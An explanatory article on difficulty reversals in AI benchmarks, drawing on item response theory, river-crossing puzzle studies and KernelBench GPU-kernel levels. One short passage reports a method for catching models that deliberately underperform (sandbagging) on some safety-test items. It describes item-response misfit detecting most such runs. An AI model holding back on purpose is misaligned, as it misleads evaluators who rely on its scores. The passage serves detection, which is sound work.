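# When nominally harder task variants turn out easier for AI systems

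## What makes a task "harder", and for whom

OpenAI's *o1 system card*, published in September 2024, reports how its o1-preview model did on hacking challenges at high-school, collegiate and professional level. The model solved a few of the professional challenges and none of the collegiate ones.

Tests of AI systems often sort tasks into levels such as easy, medium and hard. The level that a task's makers give it is its difficulty label, and the tasks that share a label form a split. Most readers expect the pass rate, the share of tasks (or attempts) that a system completes, to fall from the easy split to the hard one. A reversal is a result in which a system does better on the variant labelled harder. Reversals matter because people use labels to forecast, assuming that a system that fails the medium tasks would fail the hard ones too. How safe that assumption is depends partly on where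 the labels come from.

### Where difficulty labels come from

Most difficulty labels are based on the task makers' judgment, the share of people who succeed, the time people take, the level of the course or contest the task comes from, or a setting that controls the task's size.

Difficulty labels often combine human judgment with contest level. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) describes two collections of competition problems whose labels come from a ten-point scale on which contest specialists rank whole competitions. Those competitions are already set at different levels. For example, the numbers in the names of the American contests AMC 8, AMC 10 and AMC 12 are school grades. Other test makers have less information to work from, and Ding, Deng and colleagues, in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, criticize labels based on the opinions of a few validators.

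Their own collection uses success rates where possible. For mathematics contests, they start from the percentage of students who solved each problem. For programming problems and chess puzzles, they use rating systems from competitive chess and treat each attempt as a game between a person and a problem, so a problem gets a high rating if strong players fail to solve it.

Time is a looser measure of difficulty. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) describes a content moderation experiment in which people compared pairs of offensive posts. They took longest when the language in the two posts was about equally offensive, and the AI models also wrote the most reasoning on those pairs. Slowness seems to reflect difficulty in this case, but on longer tasks it may only mean that there is a lot to do. A task labeled as a day's work can consist of simple steps or hard thought.

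Difficulty can be defined by a task's size, without any data from people. *SPARK* (2026) scores the difficulty of its 4,500 computer-generated puzzles from features such as the length of a chain of rules or the number of points in a network, so bigger puzzles count as harder by definition. The scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each type of puzzle.

For people, these measures tend to agree, so people rarely worry about which one a label uses. For AI systems, they can disagree. Helzerman and colleagues collected 360 problems from the Putnam, a very hard undergraduate math contest, with difficulty labels of 7, 8 or 9. The correlation between label and human score had a strength of 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Six language models (AI systems that produce text) were about equally accurate at all three levels. Most of the six were small and none was trained to reason at length, so the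 result may not hold for current systems. But the narrow range of labels can't fully explain the models' flat accuracy, since human scores followed the labels closely over the same range.

Benchmark makers can also derive difficulty labels directly from AI results. Ding and colleagues labeled three older datasets this way, using results from thousands of language models, and then asked people which problem in a pair was harder. People agreed with the model-based ranking on 94% of pairs of arithmetic word problems, but on only about 74% of pairs for science questions and 73% for commonsense questions.

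### The cumulative scale and the item response formula

In 1944 the sociologist Louis Guttman described the strictest form of the ladder view of a test, a cumulative scale on which passing a hard item implies passing every easier one. Such scales were used mainly in surveys of attitudes. In the example in Kumkale's encyclopedia entry *Guttman Scale* (2018), someone who would accept immigrants as relatives by marriage would also accept them as friends, neighbours, coworkers and citizens, so the most demanding statement a person endorses determines all their answers. Five yes-or-no items can be answered in 32 ways, but only six of them fit a cumulative scale. In a passage reprinted in *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal* (1998), Guttman also proved that answers follow this pattern if and only if the items are all functions of "a single quantitative variable". Real data rarely fit perfectly,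 and Kumkale describes survey designers revising their items until the total score reproduces over 90% of the answers.

Item response theory softens the ladder into probabilities. It is a statistical model that places test-takers and questions on one scale and predicts who will answer what. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the two-parameter version, which comes to this:

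P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P(pass) is the chance that a test-taker passes a task. θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the task's difficulty, in the same units. The discrimination, a, is positive and sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability near b. exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets.

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of passing is 50%. With *a* = 1, a test-taker one unit above the task's difficulty passes 73% of the time, and one who is one unit below passes 27% of the time. With *a* = 3, the figures are 95% and 5%. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that the curve turns into a step as *a* grows without limit. Guttman's scale is this limiting case.

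AI researchers now use this approach widely. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fits the formula to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts model capabilities and the difficulties of whole benchmarks on a single scale. The formula also supports adaptive testing, where the next question depends on the previous answers.

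If every task has the same a, the task with the higher b is harder for everyone. If a varies, the curves can cross, so which task is harder can depend on the test-taker's ability. Suppose an easy task has b = 0 and a = 3, and a hard one has b = 1 and a = 0.5. A strong test-taker at θ = 2 passes the easy task almost always and the hard one 62% of the time. A weak one at θ = −2 passes the easy task 0.2% of the time and the hard one 18%. This matters in practice because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark they fitted.

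Guessing has a similar effect. Peh and colleagues describe a three-parameter version for multiple-choice questions, with a floor, c, below which the pass rate can't fall however weak the test-taker. They show that the same floor appears when candidates can use an AI assistant, because a candidate without the skill can submit the assistant's answer. A shortcut, meaning a way to pass a task without the skill its makers meant to test, creates the same kind of floor. Suppose a = 1 for both tasks, the easy task has b = 0 and no shortcut, and the hard task has b = 2 and a shortcut that works a quarter of the time. A system at θ = −2 then passes the easy task 12% of the time and the hard one 26% of the time.

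### Two skills, two orders

The formula so far gives each test-taker a single ability, which may be too few. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one underlying factor accounted for 47% of the variation between models on their eight benchmarks, and three factors accounted for 77%. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, describes a version of the formula that replaces θ with a list of abilities and gives each task its own weight for each ability.

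An invented example shows what this does to the order of tasks. Suppose two skills matter: knowing rare facts, and keeping track of many small steps. One task is to add up a long ledger of expenses. The other is to name a rare plant disease from its symptoms. Both tasks need both skills, in different proportions, and in place of a(θ − b) the formula takes these sums:

- Ledger: 0.5 × knowledge + 1.5 × tracking − 2
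- Plant disease: 1.5 × knowledge + 0.5 × tracking − 2

| Test-takers | Ledger | Plant disease |
|---|---|---|
| People (knowledge 0, tracking 2) | sum 1, pass rate 73% | sum −1, pass rate 27% |
| AI systems (knowledge 2, tracking 0) | sum −1, pass rate 27% | sum 1, pass rate 73% |

Designers who tested the tasks on people would label the ledger task easy and the plant disease task hard. AI systems would then score 46 percentage points higher on the task labeled hard, even though nobody had made a mistake. Both tasks have the same fixed difficulty, the 2 at the end of each sum, so the difference in labels comes entirely from people's skills.

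The gap also changes as the systems improve. If both of their skills rise by one unit, they pass 73% of ledgers and 95% of plant diseases. If both rise by three, they pass more than 99% of each. The two orders still differ, but the scores are too close to 100% for anyone to notice.

### Differential item functioning

Test designers met this problem long before AI, when they checked exams for fairness between groups of people. They call it differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when people in different groups, with about equal knowledge and skill overall, perform in substantially different ways on one question. This definition closely follows *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003), a guide from the Educational Testing Service, a large American exam maker. The groups compared must have about equal overall ability because a group that knows more will do better on most questions, which alone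 isn't evidence that any of them is unusual.

In practice, the designers match people on their total score, compare the two groups within each band of scores, and combine the comparisons into one odds ratio. The service puts a question in its most serious category when the gap is statistically reliable and reaches 1.5 on its own scale, which is an odds ratio of about 1.9 under the conversion that Peh and colleagues give. A question is roughly at this threshold if 50% of one group and 65% of the matched group pass it. In the invented example, where people and AI systems both average 50% over the two tasks, their odds of passing the ledger task differ by a factor of 7.4.

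Such a gap doesn't prove that a question is unfair. Zieky gives the example of a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. Matching people on total score mostly matches them on algebra, so a good geometry question may still show a gap. Similarly, a task that is oddly easy for AI systems may still be a sound test of what its makers wanted to measure.

Gaps of this kind are common in language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated questions with their English originals and found significant differential functioning in 48% of items on a school mathematics test and 32% on a broad multiple-choice exam. Across both tests, the average shift was enough to move a 50% chance of success by about 22 percentage points.

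Comparisons of people with models are less formal, and some prove less than they seem to. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, the model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong, but a test-taker who is simply better than the humans would also solve many puzzles they miss. Models' failures on items that people find easy are stronger evidence that difficulty differs between the two. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time in puzzles where people found them easily, although the words were clearly in the models' vocabulary. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), on the topics that models found hardest, people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions while the models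 stayed near chance at every level. The human scores came from only five French speakers. Still, the suggested explanation is plausible. Difficulty for a model may depend on how much its training data contained about the topic, which would make even beginner questions hard when the topic is obscure.

### Three readings of a reversal

A reversal can reflect a real difference in what is hard for the system, as with the ledger. It can also come from the success bar (the standard a result must meet to pass) or from chance in a small sample.

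The bar matters because it may be higher on some tasks than on others. Peh and colleagues explain that judges of human exams often set it by estimating how likely a barely competent candidate is to pass each question, then adding up the estimates. Many AI tests instead compare the system's results with existing ones, such as those of a reference program or human contestants. Suppose a system must write a program that runs faster than a reference. On the easy task, an expert has tuned the reference to run in 5 seconds, and the system's program takes 6. On the hard task, the reference is a first draft that takes 60 seconds, and the system's program takes 40. The system fails the easy task and passes the hard one, mostly because more work went into the easy task's reference.

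When pass rates are low, it is easy to underrate how often chance makes a harder set of tasks look easier. If a system has a 5% chance of solving each of 20 easy tasks and a 2.5% chance of solving each of 60 hard tasks, it will solve none of the easy tasks and at least one of the hard ones about 28% of the time. Anyone who looks through enough benchmarks will find reversals like this.

Even a real difference in results may not reflect a difference in ability. Under the item response formula, passing hard items while failing easy ones is improbable, and examiners have long treated this pattern as a possible sign of cheating or carelessness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for it to catch models that were holding back. When they instructed models to be extremely cautious on only some items in a safety test, this check detected at least 80% of those runs, with a false alarm rate of 10%.

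Published results often don't settle which reading is right. Ding and colleagues found that models usually did worse on harder chess puzzles, but Claude 3 Opus did well on relatively hard ones. They suggest that its training data may have contained more chess. That would explain a higher overall score, but it doesn't obviously explain why the model would improve more on harder puzzles.

### Matched variants and splits

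The best way to narrow down the interpretations is to change one thing at a time, as in a matched variant, which is the same task with one setting or rule changed. Two splits contain different tasks, which may differ in subject, length, age and scoring as well as in difficulty. Helzerman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say what causes the patterns they found, because they did not alter any problems.

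Whether language models and people have trouble with the same sentences can depend on which sentences are compared. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested both on seven sentence structures, each in a baseline version and a harder one. Some were garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong interpretation at first ("The horse raced past the barn fell"). Within each pair, the stronger models, like people, mostly did worse on the harder version. For instance, every OpenAI model did better on the baseline for one garden-path type. But when the structures were ranked by difficulty, the models' order differed from people's, mainly because the models had more trouble with garden-path sentences than with the other structures.

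Matching easy and hard versions of the same task also makes a small sample more informative. Suppose a system passes 20 of 40 easy tasks and 28 of 40 hard ones. If the tasks are unrelated, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Now suppose the tasks form 40 matched pairs, and the system passes both versions of 19 tasks, neither version of 11, only the hard version of 9 and only the easy version of 1. The ten pairs with different results split nine to one, and a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

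A matched variant isolates one source of difficulty only if the change that defines it doesn't introduce others. Test designers separate features that should alter a question's difficulty from features that should not, such as the names in a word problem. Peh and colleagues warn that when AI is involved, even surface changes require measuring the floor again. Size settings need particular care, because adding pieces to a puzzle usually makes the answer longer as well, and a system may fail because of the length alone. Even matched versions have different success bars if the reference solution changes along with the rule.

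## River-crossing puzzles: a hundred pairs easier than five

In the river-crossing puzzle, N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds up to k people. The boat can't cross empty, so someone has to bring it back each time. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the first actor's own agent is there too. Researchers can make the puzzle bigger by adding pairs, and they then use N as the difficulty label.

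Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, traces the puzzle to a collection from about the year 800, in which three husbands and their wives share a boat for two. In a nineteenth-century version, missionaries cross with cannibals, who must never outnumber them. Efimova shows how to convert a solution of either version into one for the other, so results about missionaries and cannibals also hold for agents and actors.

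### Apple's tests

For *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. They wanted tasks whose difficulty they could control, partly because contest mathematics had given them confusing results. People scored higher on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, than on the 2024 edition, but the models scored lower, possibly because the 2024 problems had leaked into their training data.

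The group measured each puzzle's complexity by its number of pieces. In the river crossing this was N, and the boat held two when N was 2 or 3 and three when N was larger. The models attempted each size 25 times, and a program checked every move.

Most models already failed at N = 3, which takes 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error after about four crossings. The same model did far better on the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, which need 31 moves, and with ten disks it often made about 100 correct moves before its first error.

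Solution length therefore can't explain which of the two puzzles was harder. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has few examples of the river crossing with more than two pairs, so the models had little to learn from. This is doubtful for N = 3, since three couples and a boat for two is the classic version. Perhaps the models didn't recognize it with actors and agents instead of couples.

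In each puzzle, accuracy fell to zero as the size grew. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. The group took this as a sign of a basic limit on how well such models can reason. However, the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

### Why a boat for three fails beyond five pairs

*Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (Spahn and Zeilberger, 2022) shows that a boat for fewer than four fails whenever the number of pairs, N, is large. Its argument is that all the agents must get from the near bank to the far one, and a boat for three can't take four agents at once, so with four or more pairs there must be a stage when agents are on both banks. During that stage every actor has to be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. Only crossings by complete pairs preserve this, and a boat for three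 has room for one pair. After one pair crosses, a pair has to bring the boat back, which leaves the same number of pairs on each bank as before.

The exact limit depends on how the stage begins and ends. At best, three actors cross first and their three agents then join them. One pair has to bring the boat back, which leaves two pairs on the far bank. To end the stage, all the agents still on the near bank must cross together, and the boat holds three. With the two pairs already across, that allows at most five pairs. According to Efimova, a boat for two is enough for up to three pairs, a boat for three is enough for four or five, and any larger number needs a boat for four.

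With six or more pairs, then, no list of moves could meet Apple's criterion for success, so failures there reflect the scoring and provide no evidence about the models. In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues kept only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They fairly pointed out that most models began failing at three pairs, where a solution does exist. They also wrote that the larger boat needed for six or more pairs makes the puzzle "less suitable for evaluating planning capabilities". If so, the number of pairs is no longer a good measure of difficulty above five.

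### The replication

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with only solvable puzzles. They ran one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times on each combination of boat capacity (two, three or four) and number of pairs (between 2 and 100).

Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It struggled most when the boat held three and there were four or five pairs. It used the most tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on those two puzzles, and had its lowest success rate on the one with five pairs. It had little trouble with the puzzles where the boat held two.

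Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a success rate. A model that solves a puzzle 74% of the time would still solve it in all ten runs about 5% of the time. But token use supports the same conclusion as the success rates, so chance is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern.

The same study also shows that Gemini wasn't good at long puzzles in general. In the Tower of Hanoi, the group asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far, so no single answer had to be long. Gemini still failed consistently with about eight or more disks (eight disks need 255 moves). Results got worse when two copies of the model took turns, and the copies often moved disks back and forth legally without making progress.

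### Why 100 pairs can be easier than five

With a boat for four, two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. Everyone is always with their partner, so no one ever breaks the rule. Each round trip takes two crossings and moves one pair to the far bank for good. After N − 2 round trips, two pairs are left on the near bank, and they cross together. The total is

2(N − 2) + 1 = 2N − 3

crossings, or 197 for 100 pairs. Spahn and Zeilberger show that no shorter solution exists once N is at least 7. The answer is long, but it only repeats one pattern while the names change.

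Five pairs with a boat that holds three people need only 11 crossings, but repeating a single pattern of moves doesn't solve the puzzle. In the solution below, a1 to a5 are the actors and A1 to A5 are their agents. Nine kinds of load fit in the boat, such as "two actors" or "one pair", regardless of which individuals they include. The last column shows how many of these kinds are safe at each crossing.

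| Crossing | Who crosses | On the far bank afterwards | Safe kinds of load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a3, a4, a5 go over | a3, a4, a5 | 4 |
| 2 | a3 comes back | a4, a5 | 3 |
| 3 | a2, a3 go over | a2, a3, a4, a5 | 4 |
| 4 | a2 comes back | a3, a4, a5 | 3 |
| 5 | A3, A4, A5 go over | pairs 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| 6 | a3, A3 come back | pairs 4, 5 | 2 |
| 7 | A1, A2, A3 go over | pairs 4, 5 and A1, A2, A3 | 2 |
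| 8 | a4 comes back | a5 and all the agents | 3 |
| 9 | a1, a2, a3 go over | everyone except a4 | 3 |
| 10 | a3 comes back | everyone except a3, a4 | 5 |
| 11 | a3, a4 go over | everyone | 2 |

Every solution has to pass through the bottleneck described above, at crossings 5 to 7, though the individuals involved can differ. At crossings 6 and 7 only two kinds of load are safe, and one of them undoes the previous crossing. A solver also has to prepare for the bottleneck by getting exactly three actors across with the boat back on the near side, long before it is obvious why that helps. Four pairs allow a little more freedom, because the stage with agents on both banks can begin with either two or three pairs on the far side.

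Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain the peak in difficulty by the small number of solutions. We can check this using the counts in Spahn and Zeilberger, who treat people of the same kind as interchangeable and count only the shortest solutions. If people of the same kind are again interchangeable, there are 3N + 1 safe arrangements, meaning ways to divide the group between the banks without breaking the rule.

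| Puzzle | Fewest crossings | Safe arrangements | Shortest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pairs, boat for two | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 pairs, boat for three | 11 | 16 | 25 |
| 100 pairs, boat for four | 197 | 301 | 361 |

The 25 solutions for five pairs come from five ways to reach the bottleneck and five ways to finish after it. The 361 solutions for 100 pairs come from 19 ways to begin and 19 ways to end, with a fixed pattern in between. Adding pairs only lengthens the middle, so the count is 361 for any puzzle with seven or more pairs.

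A small number of solutions can't be the whole explanation, though. Three pairs in a boat for two have only four shortest solutions, yet the puzzles with that boat were easy for Gemini. Their fame may have helped, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also mention that success may depend on whether similar patterns appeared in a model's training. Counting safe moves isn't enough either. In the middle of the 100-pair puzzle, only two kinds of load are safe, one pair or two pairs, just as in the bottleneck of the five-pair puzzle. But with 100 pairs the same choice works every time, so a solver that has found the pattern no longer needs to plan ahead, while with five pairs it must change tactics several times.

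### The bigger boat

An objection to this comparison is that the boat also changed, from three seats for five pairs to four seats for 100. The extra seat may have made the puzzle easier by more than the extra pairs made it harder.

The results within a single boat size are evidence against the second half of that idea. With a boat for four, neither success nor token use got consistently worse as N grew. Adding pairs made the answer longer without making the puzzle noticeably harder for Gemini. The objection is right about the seat, however. Five pairs with a boat for four would presumably have been easy too, so the reversal isn't evidence that extra pairs help. The difficulty depends on how tightly the boat limits the group, which N alone doesn't measure.

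This also counts against a common way of predicting failure from length. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen et al., 2026) approximates the chance of solving a river crossing as p^L, where p is the chance of getting one step right and L is the number of steps. If p were 99%, a model would complete 11 crossings about 90% of the time and 197 crossings about 14% of the time. Gemini instead did better on the longer puzzle. The formula works only if p is similar in every puzzle, but a model is much less likely to make a mistake when repeating a known pattern than when finding the next move in a bottleneck.

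### Size, density and search effort in 2026

Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, each with five or six levels of difficulty. The average pass rate fell as the level rose, most sharply between levels 3 and 4, so difficulty labels based on settings such as size are informative on average. On the river crossing, only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remained stable across the levels, while the other models often broke down somewhere between levels 2 and 6. The puzzle that most of the models Apple tested had failed at three pairs had become manageable, at least for the strongest models. Because the levels depend on both N and k, these results can't separate the effect of more pairs from that of a tighter limit on boat capacity.

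The levels were meant to represent comparable increases in difficulty across the puzzles, but they don't seem to. All six models solved the first three levels of Rubik's Cube with high stability, but almost all of them failed Sudoku at every level. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking had isolated successes, at level 1. Utsho and colleagues conclude that the structure of a task largely determines where models fail, which fits the contrast between the two river crossings.

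A better difficulty label could be based on size, density (the number of constraints per unknown), or the work that a conventional search program has to do. In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, Verma (2026) tested the last two on logic formulas. Each formula is a list of conditions such as "x is true or y is false", and the model has to decide whether any choice of true and false values meets them all.

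The main comparison used two families of formulas with nearly the same density. Solving either kind means selecting links in a network so that each junction has an odd or even number of selected links, as specified. No selection works, because the specifications add up to an odd total, while every link has two ends and so the total must be even. In one family the network is a ladder, and a short proof of impossibility exists. In the other it is densely interconnected, and any proof of a standard type becomes enormous as the network grows. On average, a search program called Glucose ran into up to 51 times as many dead ends on the interconnected networks as on the ladders. Verma also included random formulas with no solution, which are much denser but easy for the program.

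| Formulas with no solution | Conditions per unknown | Typical dead ends for Glucose | Llama 3.3 correct | Llama 4 correct | Mistral Large 3 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnected network | 2.67 | 5,550 | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder | about 2.67 | 117 | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random | about 6 | 43.5 | 27% | 0% | 2% |

The dead-end counts are medians for formulas with about 60 unknowns. If search effort predicted the models' failures, all three would have done better on the ladders. Two did, by 20 and 17 percentage points, but Llama 4 did 32 points worse. Pooled over the three models, the gap was 1.7 points, well within what chance could produce. Density wasn't a good general predictor either. It can't explain the large differences between the first two rows, and Llama 3.3 did better on the dense random formulas than on the interconnected networks.

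Wording mattered more, at least for one model. Verma renamed the unknowns and shuffled the conditions in five formulas that encode the impossible task of giving each pigeon its own hole when there is one fewer hole than pigeons. The changes left the logic intact but cut Llama 3.3's accuracy from 100% to under 7%. Llama 4 got all the original versions wrong and did slightly better on the shuffled ones. A difficulty label based on the formulas' logic would be the same for both versions.

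These results are better evidence against the two labels than evidence of what models find hard. Many of the scores are below the 50% expected from random guessing. Llama 4 judged every solvable random formula correctly and every unsolvable one wrongly, as it would if it always answered "solvable". Its accuracy on such formulas may reflect that habit more than any attempt at a search. The models also worked on smaller formulas than those used for the table's dead-end counts, and the gap in search effort between ladders and interconnected networks is narrower at small sizes.

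Verma therefore also looked at how much a reasoning model wrote. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the model wrote more on the ladders than on the interconnected networks, the opposite of what search effort predicts. With twice that limit, there was no clear difference. On the random formulas, which were the easiest for the search program, the model hit the smaller limit in all 28 attempts that Verma could count.

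## Writing GPU code: combined operations easier to speed up than single ones

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once, and most large AI models run on GPUs. A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU, such as one that multiplies two tables of numbers. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, but writing them takes specialist knowledge of the chip and its memory.

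*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on writing GPU code. Its difficulty label is based on the number of operations in a task, like the number of pairs in the river-crossing puzzle. This count also leaves out an important factor, the quality of the existing program that the model has to beat.

### How KernelBench works

KernelBench has 250 tasks. In each, the model receives a program written in PyTorch, a library for neural networks, and has to write a faster program that gives the same output. The 100 Level 1 tasks each contain a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a convolution (which slides a small filter across an image or other data). The 100 Level 2 tasks each contain a short sequence of operations, and the 50 Level 3 tasks are whole neural networks. Later papers often treat the levels as grades of difficulty. *Kernel-Smith* (2026),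 which presents a system for improving kernels by trial and error, labels them easy, medium and hard.

A program counts as correct if its output matches the original's on five sets of random inputs, within a small tolerance. Its speed-up is the original program's running time divided by its own. The score is called fast_p:

fast_p = (tasks with correct code and a speed-up above p) / (all tasks)

With p = 0, the score measures only correctness. With p = 1, the program must also run at least slightly faster than the original. A correct program that takes 1 millisecond where the original takes 1.5 counts towards fast_1 but not fast_2.

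### Three models out of seven

Ouyang and colleagues gave seven models one attempt at each task. These are their fast_1 scores against ordinary PyTorch:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 12% | 36% | 2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 10% | 24% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 0% | 2% |
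| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Only R1, o1 and GPT-4o did better on Level 2 than on Level 1, and GPT-4o did so by a single task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and both Llama models did worse. A gap as large as R1's would occur by chance about once in 10,000 times, and one as large as o1's about once in 100. Ouyang and colleagues also ran R1's programs on five other types of GPU, and on all of them its Level 2 result was at least 21 percentage points higher than its Level 1 result.

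The paper's introduction gives R1's Level 3 score as 12%, but the table gives 2%. The table must be right, because only 8% of R1's Level 3 programs were correct, and fast_1 counts only correct programs.

### Was Level 2 code easier to get right?

A model can fail a task by writing incorrect code or correct code that is too slow. Dividing fast_1 by fast_0 separates the two by giving the share of correct programs that run faster than PyTorch.

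| Model | Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Correct | 67% | 62% | 8% |
| | Faster, if correct | 18% | 58% | 25% |
| OpenAI o1 | Correct | 55% | 56% | 56% |
| | Faster, if correct | 18% | 43% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Correct | 43% | 6% | 30% |
| | Faster, if correct | 14% | 67% | 27% |

R1 and o1 wrote correct programs about as often on Level 2 as on Level 1, while V3 was correct much less often on Level 2. But correct programs were far more likely to beat PyTorch on Level 2 than on Level 1. This was true even of V3, although only six of its Level 2 programs were correct, four of which beat PyTorch. V3's overall score shows no reversal because it so rarely wrote a correct Level 2 program.

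For one pair of tasks, the combined operation also seemed easier to write correctly. R1 made ten attempts at a plain three-dimensional convolution, with feedback after each, and never wrote a correct program. It wrote four in ten attempts at a Level 2 task that adds two more steps to such a convolution. Ouyang and colleagues found this interesting because the second task is arguably harder.

However, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *KernelBench-Verified* that the correct answer to the Level 2 task is always zero. The step after the convolution shifts the numbers so that they average zero, and the last step takes their average. A program could get the convolution badly wrong and still pass, so the comparison is weak evidence of which task was harder for R1.

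### Why merging steps saves time

For common operations such as matrix multiplication, PyTorch uses code that experts at NVIDIA, the chip's maker, have tuned closely. In one test by Ouyang and colleagues, o1's kernel for a standard matrix multiplication took 3.39 milliseconds, while PyTorch's took 0.40. Existing convolution code was still hard to beat in 2026. In *AlphaLab* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote kernels over many rounds of experiments, but their convolution kernels ran at only 5% to 73% of the existing code's speed.

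Level 2 tasks offer an easier way to save time. *KernelBench*, a blog post by the Scaling Intelligence Lab, the Stanford group behind the benchmark, explains that a script built each task from one main operation, such as a matrix multiplication, followed by two to five simpler ones. Ordinary PyTorch runs these operations one at a time. Each step reads its input from the GPU's main memory and writes its result back, even if the next step needs that result immediately.

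Suppose a program adds a number to every entry of a tensor (a table of numbers with any number of dimensions), then replaces negative entries with zero, then doubles every entry. Each step is so simple that moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. Run separately, the three steps each read and write the whole tensor. A merged kernel reads each entry once, does all three calculations, and writes the result once.

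If the tensor takes up one gigabyte and the GPU can move 3,350 gigabytes per second, as NVIDIA's H100 can, each trip through memory takes about 0.3 milliseconds. Six trips take 1.8 milliseconds and two take 0.6, so merging the steps can make the program up to three times as fast. Merging k such steps can make it up to k times as fast.

The gain is smaller when the main operation is slow. If a matrix multiplication that takes 1.8 milliseconds comes before the three steps, merging them cuts the total from 3.6 to 2.4 milliseconds, a speed-up of 1.5. That still passes because fast_1 requires only a speed-up above 1. The benchmark's instructions also let a model replace some operations and leave others to PyTorch. On Level 2, a model can therefore keep NVIDIA's matrix multiplication and improve only the simple steps around it, whereas a Level 1 matrix multiplication task has no other steps to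 improve.

Some Level 1 tasks are also easy to speed up. One of them multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along one diagonal. The PyTorch program builds the whole diagonal matrix and does a full multiplication. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a kernel that only scales each row and runs 13 times as fast. Another task, the GELU function, counts as a single operation, but its PyTorch program runs seven separate steps. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 merged the steps, making the program 8.5 times as fast.

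If the reversal comes from inefficiencies in the PyTorch programs, a system that isn't a language model should show it too. *EGG* (2026), which describes another kernel-writing system, also reports results for torch.compile, a PyTorch feature that speeds programs up by fixed rules. With its most thorough tuning, torch.compile had fast_1 scores of 66% on Level 1, 87% on Level 2 and 84% on Level 3. This is good evidence that Level 2 tasks are easier to speed up than Level 1 tasks, whatever system is used. The Level 3 score suggests that whole networks also have plenty of room for improvement, so the language models' low scores there probably reflect a real weakness.

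### Changing the program to beat

Ouyang and colleagues also measured the language models' programs against PyTorch code compiled with torch.compile. The compiler merges steps itself, which removes much of the easy speedup on Level 2. It also adds a small overhead to each run, which can make it slower than ordinary PyTorch on small tasks, especially on Level 1. The models' programs were the same in both comparisons, so any difference in their scores comes from the baseline.

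| Program to beat | R1, Level 1 | R1, Level 2 | o1, Level 1 | o1, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch | 12% | 36% | 10% | 24% |
| torch.compile, default setting | 38% | 37% | 28% | 19% |
| torch.compile, most thorough tuning | 42% | 29% | 34% | 8% |
| torch.compile, CUDA graphs | 42% | 52% | 33% | 37% |

Against the default setting, R1 scored 38%, 37% and 2% on Levels 1, 2 and 3, and all seven models did better on Level 1 than on Level 2. R1's reversal disappeared because Level 1 became easier to pass while its Level 2 score barely changed, perhaps because the overhead slows some Level 2 tasks too. For o1, Level 1 also became easier, but Level 2 became harder.

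More thorough tuning turned R1's near-tie into a clear lead for Level 1. With the CUDA graphs setting, Level 2 was again easier to speed up than Level 1, though only slightly for o1. That setting mainly cuts the delay in starting kernels and doesn't merge steps, so its results fit the explanation that merging steps makes Level 2 easier.

Human contestants can similarly set a standard that is harder to meet on some tasks than others. In Kaggle competitions, AI systems won medals more often on long projects than on medium ones.

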